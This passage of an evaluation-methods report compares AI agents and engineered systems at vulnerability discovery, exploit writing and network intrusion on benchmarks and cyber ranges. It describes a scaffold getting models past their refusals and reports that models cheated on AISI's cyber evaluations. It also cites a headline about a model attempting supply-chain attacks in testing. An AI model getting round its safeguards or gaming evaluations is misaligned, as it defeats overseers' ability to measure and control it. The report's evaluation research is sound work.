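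This partly answers the objection about the haystack. Nobody told the scanner which file to read, but someone still had to pick a few dozen findings from hundreds. Fort doesn't report whether Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough for anyone to look at. He also expects nano-analyzer to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system found, so cheap models that read everything can't yet replace a better model or a better system.

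clearbluejar reran Fort's scanner with models on a local computer and added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. False positives fell from 30 to 5, and the real flaw stayed on the list. The model hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the system, but the test covered only one known flaw. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos describes a workflow of specialised agents that needed manual steering to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw but no steering in its next investigations. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.1, running in a similar workflow, found a flaw in a widely used library without steering.

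The searches differ so much in effort that their totals can't be ranked.

| Search | Set-up | Findings | Human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2025 | Engineered agent | One flaw, severity 7.2 of 10 | Analysts supplied signs of a planned attack | Not disclosed |
| AISLE, curl, August 2026 | Engineered system | Six low-severity flaws from 29 reports | Maintainers judged the reports | Not stated |
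| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | Claude Code with one agent per file | Several dozen, the worst a remote crash | Anthropic chose the target; people checked reports | Under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview, FFmpeg | Same | Several flaws, three of them fixed by April 2026 | Same | About $10,000 |
| nano-analyzer, FreeBSD | Fixed steps with a very small model | One bug confirmed, others under investigation | People reviewed the top 30 to 40 findings | Under $100, including other tests |

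The GPT-5.4 nano scan of FreeBSD cost less than a third of a cent per file, while an average Mythos Preview run on OpenBSD cost up to $20. Mythos Preview could also run the program and test its own guesses, which people and coding assistants had to do for GPT-5.4 nano.

### What curl's maintainers received

The curl project publishes what happens to the security reports it receives, including the useless ones. Before 2025, more than 15% described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in many false reports written by AI. The project stopped paying rewards for them at the end of January 2026.

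Report quality then recovered. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says that 15% to 16% of reports since March have been confirmed, and that nearly every report now involves AI. The table compares that share with three batches from known tools.

| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 (21%), counted within days |
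| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

Mythos Preview had labelled all five of its claims about curl "confirmed", but three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reports that Mozilla credited the same model with 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser. Firefox is far larger than curl, which several AI tools had already searched. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He gives no separate figure for OpenAI's tool. The number of flaws a model finds depends heavily on the target and on earlier searches of it.

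The first scan found one flaw in curl, but more remained. The next release, in June, fixed 18 flaws, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic runs for open-source projects, has the lowest share of confirmed vulnerabilities in the table, but 41 of its 45 reports described real problems. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 36 of these were ordinary bugs that the scanner had labelled as vulnerabilities. The curl project had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The other four reports were wrong, and one of them recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

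Even accurate reports take time to handle. In spring 2026, curl received more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. In July, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports to give themselves a rest. Even a scanner that costs little to run therefore creates work for the people who check its findings.

AISLE found flaws in curl that the AI developers' own tools had missed. Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more, and AISLE's 29 reports arrived within a day. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, calls the result "six to zero". Stenberg's statement was public before AISLE's search, so Fort couldn't have picked the comparison afterwards. But the score leaves out the flaws that the other tools had reported earlier, which curl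 had already fixed. Fort also doesn't say which models AISLE used or how much it spent, so the six flaws may reflect a better system, a better model or a longer search.

Three weeks later, an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, although Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely. If the error was already in the code in August, AISLE missed it. AISLE found more flaws in that period and Anthropic found the most serious one, so their findings don't show which approach is better.

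The flaws in curl suggest where engineering could help most. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by November, a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14. Most of the rest involve curl doing something it shouldn't, such as accepting the wrong certificate or cookie, which a sanitizer can't detect. Five of the six flaws AISLE found were of this sort. Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer confirms them reliably. For other flaws, as with those in websites, a system with its own validators could plausibly do better than a plain agent.

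The 81 flaws can't show whether it does. Stenberg writes that reporters rarely name the model or tool they used, and that the maintainers don't really care which one it was.

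## From finding flaws to exploitation and network intrusion

Most people who found flaws in curl, SQLite and FFmpeg reported them to the maintainers and stopped there. An attacker would have to go on to exploit a flaw to gain anything from it. If engineered systems bring out extra ability only in finding flaws, official assessments could still be roughly right about the risk of attacks.

### Six stages of an attack

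Someone who has an image that crashes the image library from the earlier example has completed only the first of six stages:

1. Crash. The image makes the library fail, which proves that the flaw exists.
2. Controlled memory access. A modified image makes the library read or overwrite memory that the attacker chooses.
3. Working exploit. The attacker uses that access to run their own code, despite the protections that modern software adds.
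4. Foothold. A victim opens the image, and the attacker gains lasting access to one machine in a company's network.
5. Movement. The attacker collects passwords from that machine and uses them to reach others.
6. Final goal. The attacker copies the customer database, for example.

Many attacks skip some of these stages. An attacker with a stolen password starts at the foothold stage, and most attacks on websites don't involve memory errors.

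The AI Cyber Challenge took attacks only as far as a crash, but several other tests go further. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separately scores finding a flaw and exploiting a known one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working exploit. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their system, ARTEMIS, on a live university network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. AISI's cyber ranges cover the last stages of an attack.

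| Test | What the agent starts with | Where the test ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Source code and a fuzz target | Crash, plus a patch |
| BountyBench, Detect | Source code and a running application | Working exploit for one application |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, plus a description of the flaw | Working exploit for one application |
| ExploitBench | A known browser flaw and its patch | Attacker's code runs inside the browser engine |
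| ARTEMIS study | Student account on a live network | Confirmed flaws, some giving control of a machine |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | Access to a simulated company network | Data stolen from a protected database |
| AISI, "Zero Energy" | Access to a hardened simulated network | Administrator's scrambled password |

No test covers every step from finding a flaw to exploiting it and breaking into a network. An agent may do well on ExploitBench without being able to move through a network, or finish "The Last Ones" without being able to write a browser exploit.

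### When exploiting the flaw is the easier part

BountyBench contains 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. The owners had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. In the Detect task, the agent has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The exploit counts as a success if it works on the vulnerable application and fails on at least one repaired version, or if it does certain kinds of general damage, such as making the server unavailable. In the Exploit task, the agent gets a description of one flaw and has to write an exploit that passes a specific check.

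With up to three attempts, the best agent on the Detect tasks succeeded on 12.5% of them, and the best agent on the Exploit tasks succeeded on 67.5%. These agents were therefore much better at using a flaw than at finding one. Agents performed better when Zhang and colleagues gave them more information about the flaw.

One of the applications, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers that didn't check whether a user was allowed to delete a project. An agent that knows this only has to log in as one user and delete another user's project. Flaws like this one take little work to exploit once found, so a system that gets better at finding them also gets better at attacking.

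The choice of scaffold affected attack and repair differently. The simple agents used a loop based on the one in *Cybench*, with at most 50 model calls.

| Set-up | Exploit tasks solved | Patch tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 67.5% | 60% at most |
| All five simple agents | 37.5% to 67.5% | 35% to 60% |

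One of the five simple agents used o3, the same model as Codex, and Codex beat it by at least 30 points at repair. Claude Code likewise led the simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by at least 27.5 points at repair, but trailed it by 10 points at exploitation. Extended thinking may explain some of that gap, which is only four flaws. Still, a scaffold that helped a lot with repair evidently didn't help much with exploitation. The models are from early 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

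### Sixteen checks in a browser engine

Memory flaws in a browser take much more work to exploit after they are discovered. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome and Edge. It leaves V8's standard protections on, including a sandbox that confines memory errors to a limited area. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw.

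The agent gets the source code, debugging tools, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. It can submit attempts to an automatic grader any number of times, and the grader reports which of 16 checks each attempt passed.

The checks follow the stages of building an exploit. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control of memory inside the sandbox, escape the sandbox and finally run its own code. For example, the grader tests whether an exploit can read memory by placing a random number in memory and checking whether the exploit can retrieve it. The grader repeats such tests with new numbers and locations, so an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails.

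Lee and Brumley ran each model three times per flaw and counted the best result. Their main set-up was a bare loop that didn't manage the model's context. In a second set-up, the program gave the model guidance, such as a prompt to continue if it stopped early. For GPT-5.5, they also tried Codex.

| Set-up | Triggered the flaw, of 41 | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost of one attempt |
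|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bare loop | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bare loop | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Mythos Preview, bare loop | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

For GPT-5.5, a better scaffold helped with the early stages but barely helped with the last ones. With Codex as the scaffold, the model gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, up from 13, at a fifth of the cost, but it produced only one complete exploit. Someone who measured GPT-5.5's improvement by crashes and early progress would have greatly overestimated the scaffold's value to an attacker.

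Changing the model made a far larger difference. Mythos Preview produced 18 complete exploits in the bare loop. In one case, it completed a route that Lee and another exploit developer had privately rejected as too complex.

Lee and Brumley think the other models lacked the necessary reasoning and that a larger budget wouldn't have helped much. They argue this partly on the grounds that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures contradict that ratio. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview gained its first control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns and finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200. They also point out that the other models' failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, which is better evidence against a budget limit, although a scaffold can sometimes correct a model's habit of stopping early. Coaching helped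 GPT-5.5 gain some control inside the sandbox on nine more flaws, but the coached model got past the sandbox on only one, compared with two in the bare loop.

A system engineered for writing exploits, with its own memory-analysis tools and separate agents for each stage, might have helped GPT-5.5 more than coaching or Codex, neither of which is such a system.

ExploitBench also leaves out some of an attacker's work. The agents were told which flaw to use and which version of V8 to attack. They didn't have to hide from security software or keep access after their code ran.

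By September 2026, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had apparently achieved a perfect score on the benchmark. Gooding reports this in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, based on OpenAI's announcement. Any further improvement in Astra's ability to write exploits would therefore have to show up on harder targets or as lower costs.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

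ARTEMIS provides the most direct evidence about headroom in network attacks, because Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds on the same network. They built ARTEMIS to work for longer than existing agents could. Its supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents with instructions written for each job. When its context fills up, the system summarises its progress, clears the context and continues. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

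The target was a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and spent up to ten hours searching for flaws over four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only its first ten hours. They also ran six existing agents: Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, another multi-agent system called Incalmo, and two versions of CyAgent, the simple agent from *Cybench*.

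The score for each flaw combined severity and technical difficulty. A critical flaw earned 8 points for severity and an informational one earned 1. The scoring favoured participants who completed an attack. A demonstrated exploit earned D + E, where D is the difficulty of finding the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it, but only confirming that the flaw existed earned D − 0.2E.

In the table, the numbers of valid and false findings come from the percentages that Lin and colleagues report.

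| Participant | Model | Valid findings | False findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | None | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Five supervisor models, Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
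| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | Stalled early |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but both versions made far more false claims than the professionals did. Of the two versions' 22 submissions, 7 were wrong, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71.

When both used GPT-5, ARTEMIS found two more valid flaws than Codex and scored 14.6 points higher. Most of that lead came from points for difficulty, where ARTEMIS earned 24.2 and Codex 12.6, while their severity points were close, at 29 and 26. ARTEMIS therefore got GPT-5 to complete harder attacks, but only slightly more attacks in total.

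These runs weren't of equal length. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, so about 30 such runs would have fit into ten hours. Some of ARTEMIS's lead may come simply from working longer, and a short script that restarts Codex with its old notes might have produced part of the same gain. Each set-up was also run only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for reliable statistical tests.

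Claude Code and MAPTA scored nothing because their models refused the task, while ARTEMIS got the same models to attempt it. This difference matters for judging how well a public model's safeguards work. But it doesn't show capability that an assessment would miss if it tested a model with its safeguards switched off, because that model wouldn't refuse.

Lin and colleagues credit the difference between the two versions of ARTEMIS to stronger models. But the version with several supervisor models also cost more than three times as much, at $944 for 16 hours against $291 with GPT-5 alone.

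ARTEMIS had no clear advantage on short tasks. On *Cybench*, it solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%. The gap corresponds to one task out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute it to chance and say that ARTEMIS improves planning without adding security knowledge. If so, a tester who compared the two scaffolds only on CTFs would wrongly conclude that the engineering made no difference.

The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it could often carry out an attack but failed to notice the opportunity. One flaw let an attacker control Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page. Eight of the ten professionals found it, but ARTEMIS had trouble operating the page, reported some minor problems and moved on.

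Working from the command line also helped ARTEMIS break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, or roughly $30 per valid finding over the ten scored hours. The professionals' fees came to about $290 per valid finding. The $30 excludes the cost of building ARTEMIS and of the two people who watched it, one following the agent and the other monitoring the network.

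The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether ARTEMIS could have avoided detection.

### The 32-step network and its successor

AISI's range "The Last Ones" covers the attack through to its final goal. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps, which include stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate.

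The scaffold was much closer to a plain agent than to ARTEMIS. McFadyen and colleagues describe a standard agent loop with common hacking tools and some extra security tools. The scaffold also compresses the model's history when it gets too long, so an attempt can continue for up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | "The Last Ones" | 0 of 10 |
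| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "Zero Energy" | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. A later version that AISI received finished twice as many attempts as the April version. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 18% of the time. But the improvement was probably real, because the later version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", where the April version had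 failed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

"The Last Ones" had no active defenders or defensive software, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has three separately administered networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. Its builders planted no route for the model to find.

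GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools.

The result is less impressive than it appears, because the range had a configuration error. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without login details. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

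The attack-detection software worked automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so completing a range is convincing evidence of a model's capability only if someone has checked how the model reached the goal.

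### Why engineering might help less with intrusion

Bug finding suits automation because a crash gives exact and immediate feedback. A system can run thousands of attempts on its own copy of a program, and a failed attempt costs only money.

An exploit developer still has much of this advantage. Anyone can install the same version of V8 and test an exploit privately, although ExploitBench's grader gives more detailed feedback than most attackers would have. Crashes are also less useful for some of V8's flaws, which make the engine produce incorrect machine code without causing a memory error that a sanitizer would detect.

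Attackers usually can't make a copy of a company's network, and the feedback they get from the real one can be misleading. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the page would have noticed immediately.

Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the attacker out. Only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would succeed. The team might also change its passwords, so a second attempt could be harder. Detection would weaken engineered systems that rely on many attempts or agents. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and against an alert security team the extra activity could cancel out its advantage over Codex.

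None of these tests included defenders who tried to stop the agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include them.

### Why it might help more

A small improvement in reliability matters much more in a long operation than in a short one. An agent that fails 4% of the time at each step and can't recover completes a 32-step operation in about 27% of attempts (0.96^32). If better notes and planning reduce the failure rate to 2%, it completes about 52%. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises success from 96% to 98%, a difference most CTF tests would be too small to detect.

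According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Planning and memory address this weakness, which may be why PentestGPT V2 took over more machines once it could plan and store facts. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

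The ARTEMIS results also fit this argument, since the system had no clear advantage on CTFs and a moderate one on a large network. But they are weak evidence because Codex worked for only a short time.

Newer models may need less of this help. Irregular found that average success on its long attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On "Zero Energy", the two Astra models succeeded in every run they finished. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding could still improve the results. On "Zero Energy", though, it could only have made the attacks faster or cheaper.

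GPT-5.6 Sol is a more useful test of the engineering because it failed every attempt on "Zero Energy". Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS's code, so AISI could run GPT-5.6 Sol inside it on the same range. If the model then succeeded with a similar budget, AISI's original test would have missed an ability that existed before GPT-6 Astra came out.

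## Using the open-sourced systems to test new models

Testers could use engineered systems besides ARTEMIS. All seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge published their code, so a government institute could run each new model inside Atlantis or RoboDuck and compare the result with that of its usual test. The finalists' designs differ a lot, so a model that does badly in one system might do well in another. These systems would only help test how well a model finds and patches flaws, because the competition didn't require teams to write exploits.

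### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and about 46 terabytes of storage, and it called Azure's own software to add machines as it worked. The competition's cloud environment no longer exists. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven codebases and concluded that the systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The teams behind Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain have released versions that can run on one machine, and Artiphishell has a guide for running it locally. Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse had neither. A later talk, also titled *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), lists only two of the seven projects as active.

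It was also hard to separate a system's components. Each team had written its own code for tracking model spending, rebuilding programs and testing patches, and the other components depended on it. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents would have had to rewrite one of them to work in the other's system.

The teams had also tuned their systems to the models and rules of 2025. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes ten instances of its patching agents, some set up for Claude 3.7, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Agents that used the same company's models took turns to stay within its rate limits. The team put its best agents first, partly because early patches earned more points. It also used the prompts to warn agents against particular mistakes, such as changing the fuzz target instead of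 the flawed code. A newer model might not need these warnings, and the scoring tactics don't help a tester who only wants to know whether the model can find flaws.

### How OSS-CRS runs them

OSS-CRS, released in March 2026, is a framework for running these systems on an ordinary machine. Most of its authors are at Georgia Tech, and several had worked on Atlantis. It accepts any program packaged for OSS-Fuzz, which has build scripts and fuzz targets for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

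The operator writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and sets each one's processor cores, memory and model budget in dollars. OSS-CRS first installs each system's tools, which can be reused on other programs. It then compiles the program under test, for example the image library, with the sanitizers and measuring code the systems need. Finally, it starts all the systems and lets them run until the time limit.

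Every model call goes through a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the model's provider. The proxy tracks each system's spending and rejects further calls once that system's budget is used up. It can also substitute one model for another, so the operator can, for example, send Atlantis's GPT-4o calls to a newer model without changing Atlantis's code.

OSS-CRS combines systems by giving them a shared folder for fuzzing inputs, PoVs, patches and bug candidates. One team's fuzzer can save an image that crashes the target program, and another team's agent can use it to write a patch. The systems have no other contact, so if one fails, the rest keep working. Chin and colleagues showed that this exchange works but didn't measure whether a combination finds more flaws than its best member does alone.

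Moving Atlantis to OSS-CRS took little work. Atlantis-Multilang took about three person-days, Atlantis-C more than four, and the Java bug finder about one. People who knew Atlantis less well would probably need longer. The port left out some parts, including concolic execution, which had caused compatibility problems and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition.

### The ten bugs

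Chin and colleagues ran the ported Atlantis on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each run had 16 cores, up to 24 hours and $50 for calls to Claude models and GPT-4o. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed another, and not responded to the other six.

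If each project had one run, the model calls cost at most $400 in total. The runs used up to 3,072 core-hours, or about $250 at the 8 cents per core-hour estimated earlier for the final. Together, that is at most about $65 per bug, not counting the time people spent reviewing patches and reporting bugs.

The count had fallen to seven bugs in six projects, only one of them high-severity, when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version in August. The abstract doesn't explain the change. Maintainers may have rejected some of the reports, but this is a guess.

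Team Atlanta has also used OSS-CRS on more projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), maintainers have fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more.

These discoveries show that Atlantis still works outside the competition, but they don't show how much its models contributed. OSS-CRS includes a system that only runs a standard fuzzer, so Chin and colleagues could have tried it on the same eight projects, but they don't report doing so. They also didn't give the projects to a plain agent.

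### Who has adopted it

OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026 and plans to have people check its findings before they reach maintainers. By 20 April, the bug-finding parts of all seven finalists ran in OSS-CRS, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). A cloud version was on hold while the developers waited for an Azure account.

No AI developer or government institute appears to have published a model assessment that uses OSS-CRS. One practical obstacle is that testers often cut their machines off from the internet, but this is becoming less of a problem. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for 27 July describe a new offline option and a way to install some of the required software in advance. Finalists are also building tools for comparison. FuzzingBrain's team is developing a leaderboard for CRSs, and BugBuster's team is working on a platform for evaluating models and agents.

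### A plain agent on the same flaws

The competition did not test how well a plain agent could find the flaws. The developers of OSS-CRS have also built a benchmark, and its results partly fill that gap. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* describes a set of 315 known and planted flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. Each attempt gets 16 cores, up to eight hours to find a flaw and $30 for model calls. The table gives results from OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* for 304 of the flaws, with three attempts per task.

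| Set-up | Flaws found, of 304 |
|---|---|
| Each project's own fuzzer, no model | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 244 |
| Found by at least one of these two | 250 |
| Also counting a hybrid of the two | 262 |

Claude Code found all but six of the flaws that the fuzzer found. The hybrid ran both at once and let them share inputs, but only on the tasks that they hadn't fully solved separately. It found 12 flaws that neither had found separately, so cooperation added at most 4 percentage points to their pooled results for this model. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, since Claude Code succeeded in 63% of single attempts but found 80% of the flaws in at least one of three. A full system such as Atlantis might add more, but OpenSSF hasn't published a CRSBench score for it.

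OpenSSF also ran five plain agents on 51 of the planted flaws from the competition final. Claude Code found 47 with Opus 4.6 but only 23 with the small model Haiku 4.5. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model running in OpenCode, found 43 and cost about $2 per attempt, compared with $11 for Opus 4.6. In the final, the seven finalists together had found 54 of all 63 planted flaws. A plain agent with a 2026 model can therefore find most of the flaws that the finalists needed engineered systems to find in 2025. But those flaws may have been in the newer models' training data, and OSS-CRS gives each system the fuzz target to use, whereas the finalists had to search 301.

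Gondar, a newer version of Atlantis's Java techniques, provides somewhat better evidence that engineering helps. One agent tries to reach a dangerous line of code, another tries to trigger the flaw there, and both exchange inputs with a fuzzer. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gondar on 54 Java flaws. Gondar triggered 41, while the standard Java fuzzer triggered eight, even when it ran on 50 cores for 24 hours per fuzz target. Turning off the second agent halved the number of flaws Gondar triggered.

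The agents and the fuzzer found seven of the 54 flaws (13%) only by working together. That is a larger share than in CRSBench, but CRSBench used different flaws and models. The agents were also Gondar's own. Fleischer and colleagues tried seven models in Gondar but didn't test a plain agent such as Claude Code, which might have found some of the seven flaws.

### An experiment that would measure headroom

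To separate the effect of the model from that of the system, testers need at least four set-ups, with an older and a newer model each run in both a plain agent and an engineered system. All four should attempt the same tasks with the same total budget for model calls and computing. A fifth run of the engineered system without a model would show what its fuzzers and other tools can find alone.

Suppose that there are 100 tasks and the results are as follows. The scores are invented.

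| | Plain agent | Engineered system | Effect of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Newer model | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| Effect of the newer model | 35 | 20 | −15 |

Averaged over both rows, the engineered system adds 17.5 points. Averaged over both columns, the newer model adds 27.5. But the averages hide the fact that the system helps the older model much more. This difference is the interaction. With A for the plain agent, E for the engineered system, and O and N for the older and newer models, it is

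[P(E, N) − P(A, N)] − [P(E, O) − P(A, O)] = 10 − 25 = −15.

A negative interaction means that the newer model gains less from the engineering, so ordinary tests miss less of its ability. If the newer model had scored 95 in the engineered system, the interaction would be +5, and ordinary tests would be missing more with each generation.

Scores close to 100% can produce a negative interaction by themselves, because there is little left to gain. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, helps check for this. In this example, the system multiplies the older model's odds by about 2.9 and the newer model's by about 1.6. The system still helps the newer model less on this measure, so the 100% limit doesn't fully explain the interaction.

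To find the headroom, testers also need the fifth run. Suppose the engineered system solves 25 tasks without a model, and the older model's plain agent solves 10 of those 25 while the newer model's solves 20.

| | Plain agent | Plain agent or tools without a model | Full system | Left for better use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Newer model | 65 | 70 | 75 | 5 |

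The headroom is then about 10 points for the older model and 5 for the newer one. The other 10 points of the interaction arise because the newer model can find most of what the fuzzers find. When testers pool the results of the plain agent and the tools, the two would have to split one budget for the comparison to be fair.

A hundred tasks would barely be enough to detect a change in the system's advantage over the plain agent. For example, with the older model, the system might solve 30 tasks that the plain agent misses and miss 5 that the plain agent solves. With the newer model, those numbers might be 15 and 5. The system's advantage would then fall from 25 percentage points to 10, and this interaction of −15 points would have a standard error of about 7. Three hundred tasks would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which is still too large to distinguish a headroom of 10 points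 from one of 5.

CRSBench already has scores for a fuzzer and for a plain agent with Opus 4.6, and its starter example is an Atlantis component that needs no model. The missing scores are for the ported Atlantis on the same tasks, with an old model and with a new one.

### What could go wrong

OSS-CRS can send Atlantis's requests to a new model, but the prompts would still be the ones Team Atlanta wrote for the old models. Atlantis also sends some of its work to small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, and if an expensive model did all of this work, the budget might run out early. Testers could give a small team a fixed time, say two weeks, to retune the system on a separate set of practice flaws. The team would have to spend as long improving the plain agent, or the result would partly measure the effort spent on tuning. Reporting scores from before and after the retuning would show how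 much it mattered.

Refusals could distort the comparison in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the university network test in Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS. If testers score a refusal as a failure, the engineered system looks more capable because it got around a safeguard. AI developers, and institutes they give access to, can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards. Other testers can at least count refusals separately and leave out tasks that a model refused in either set-up.

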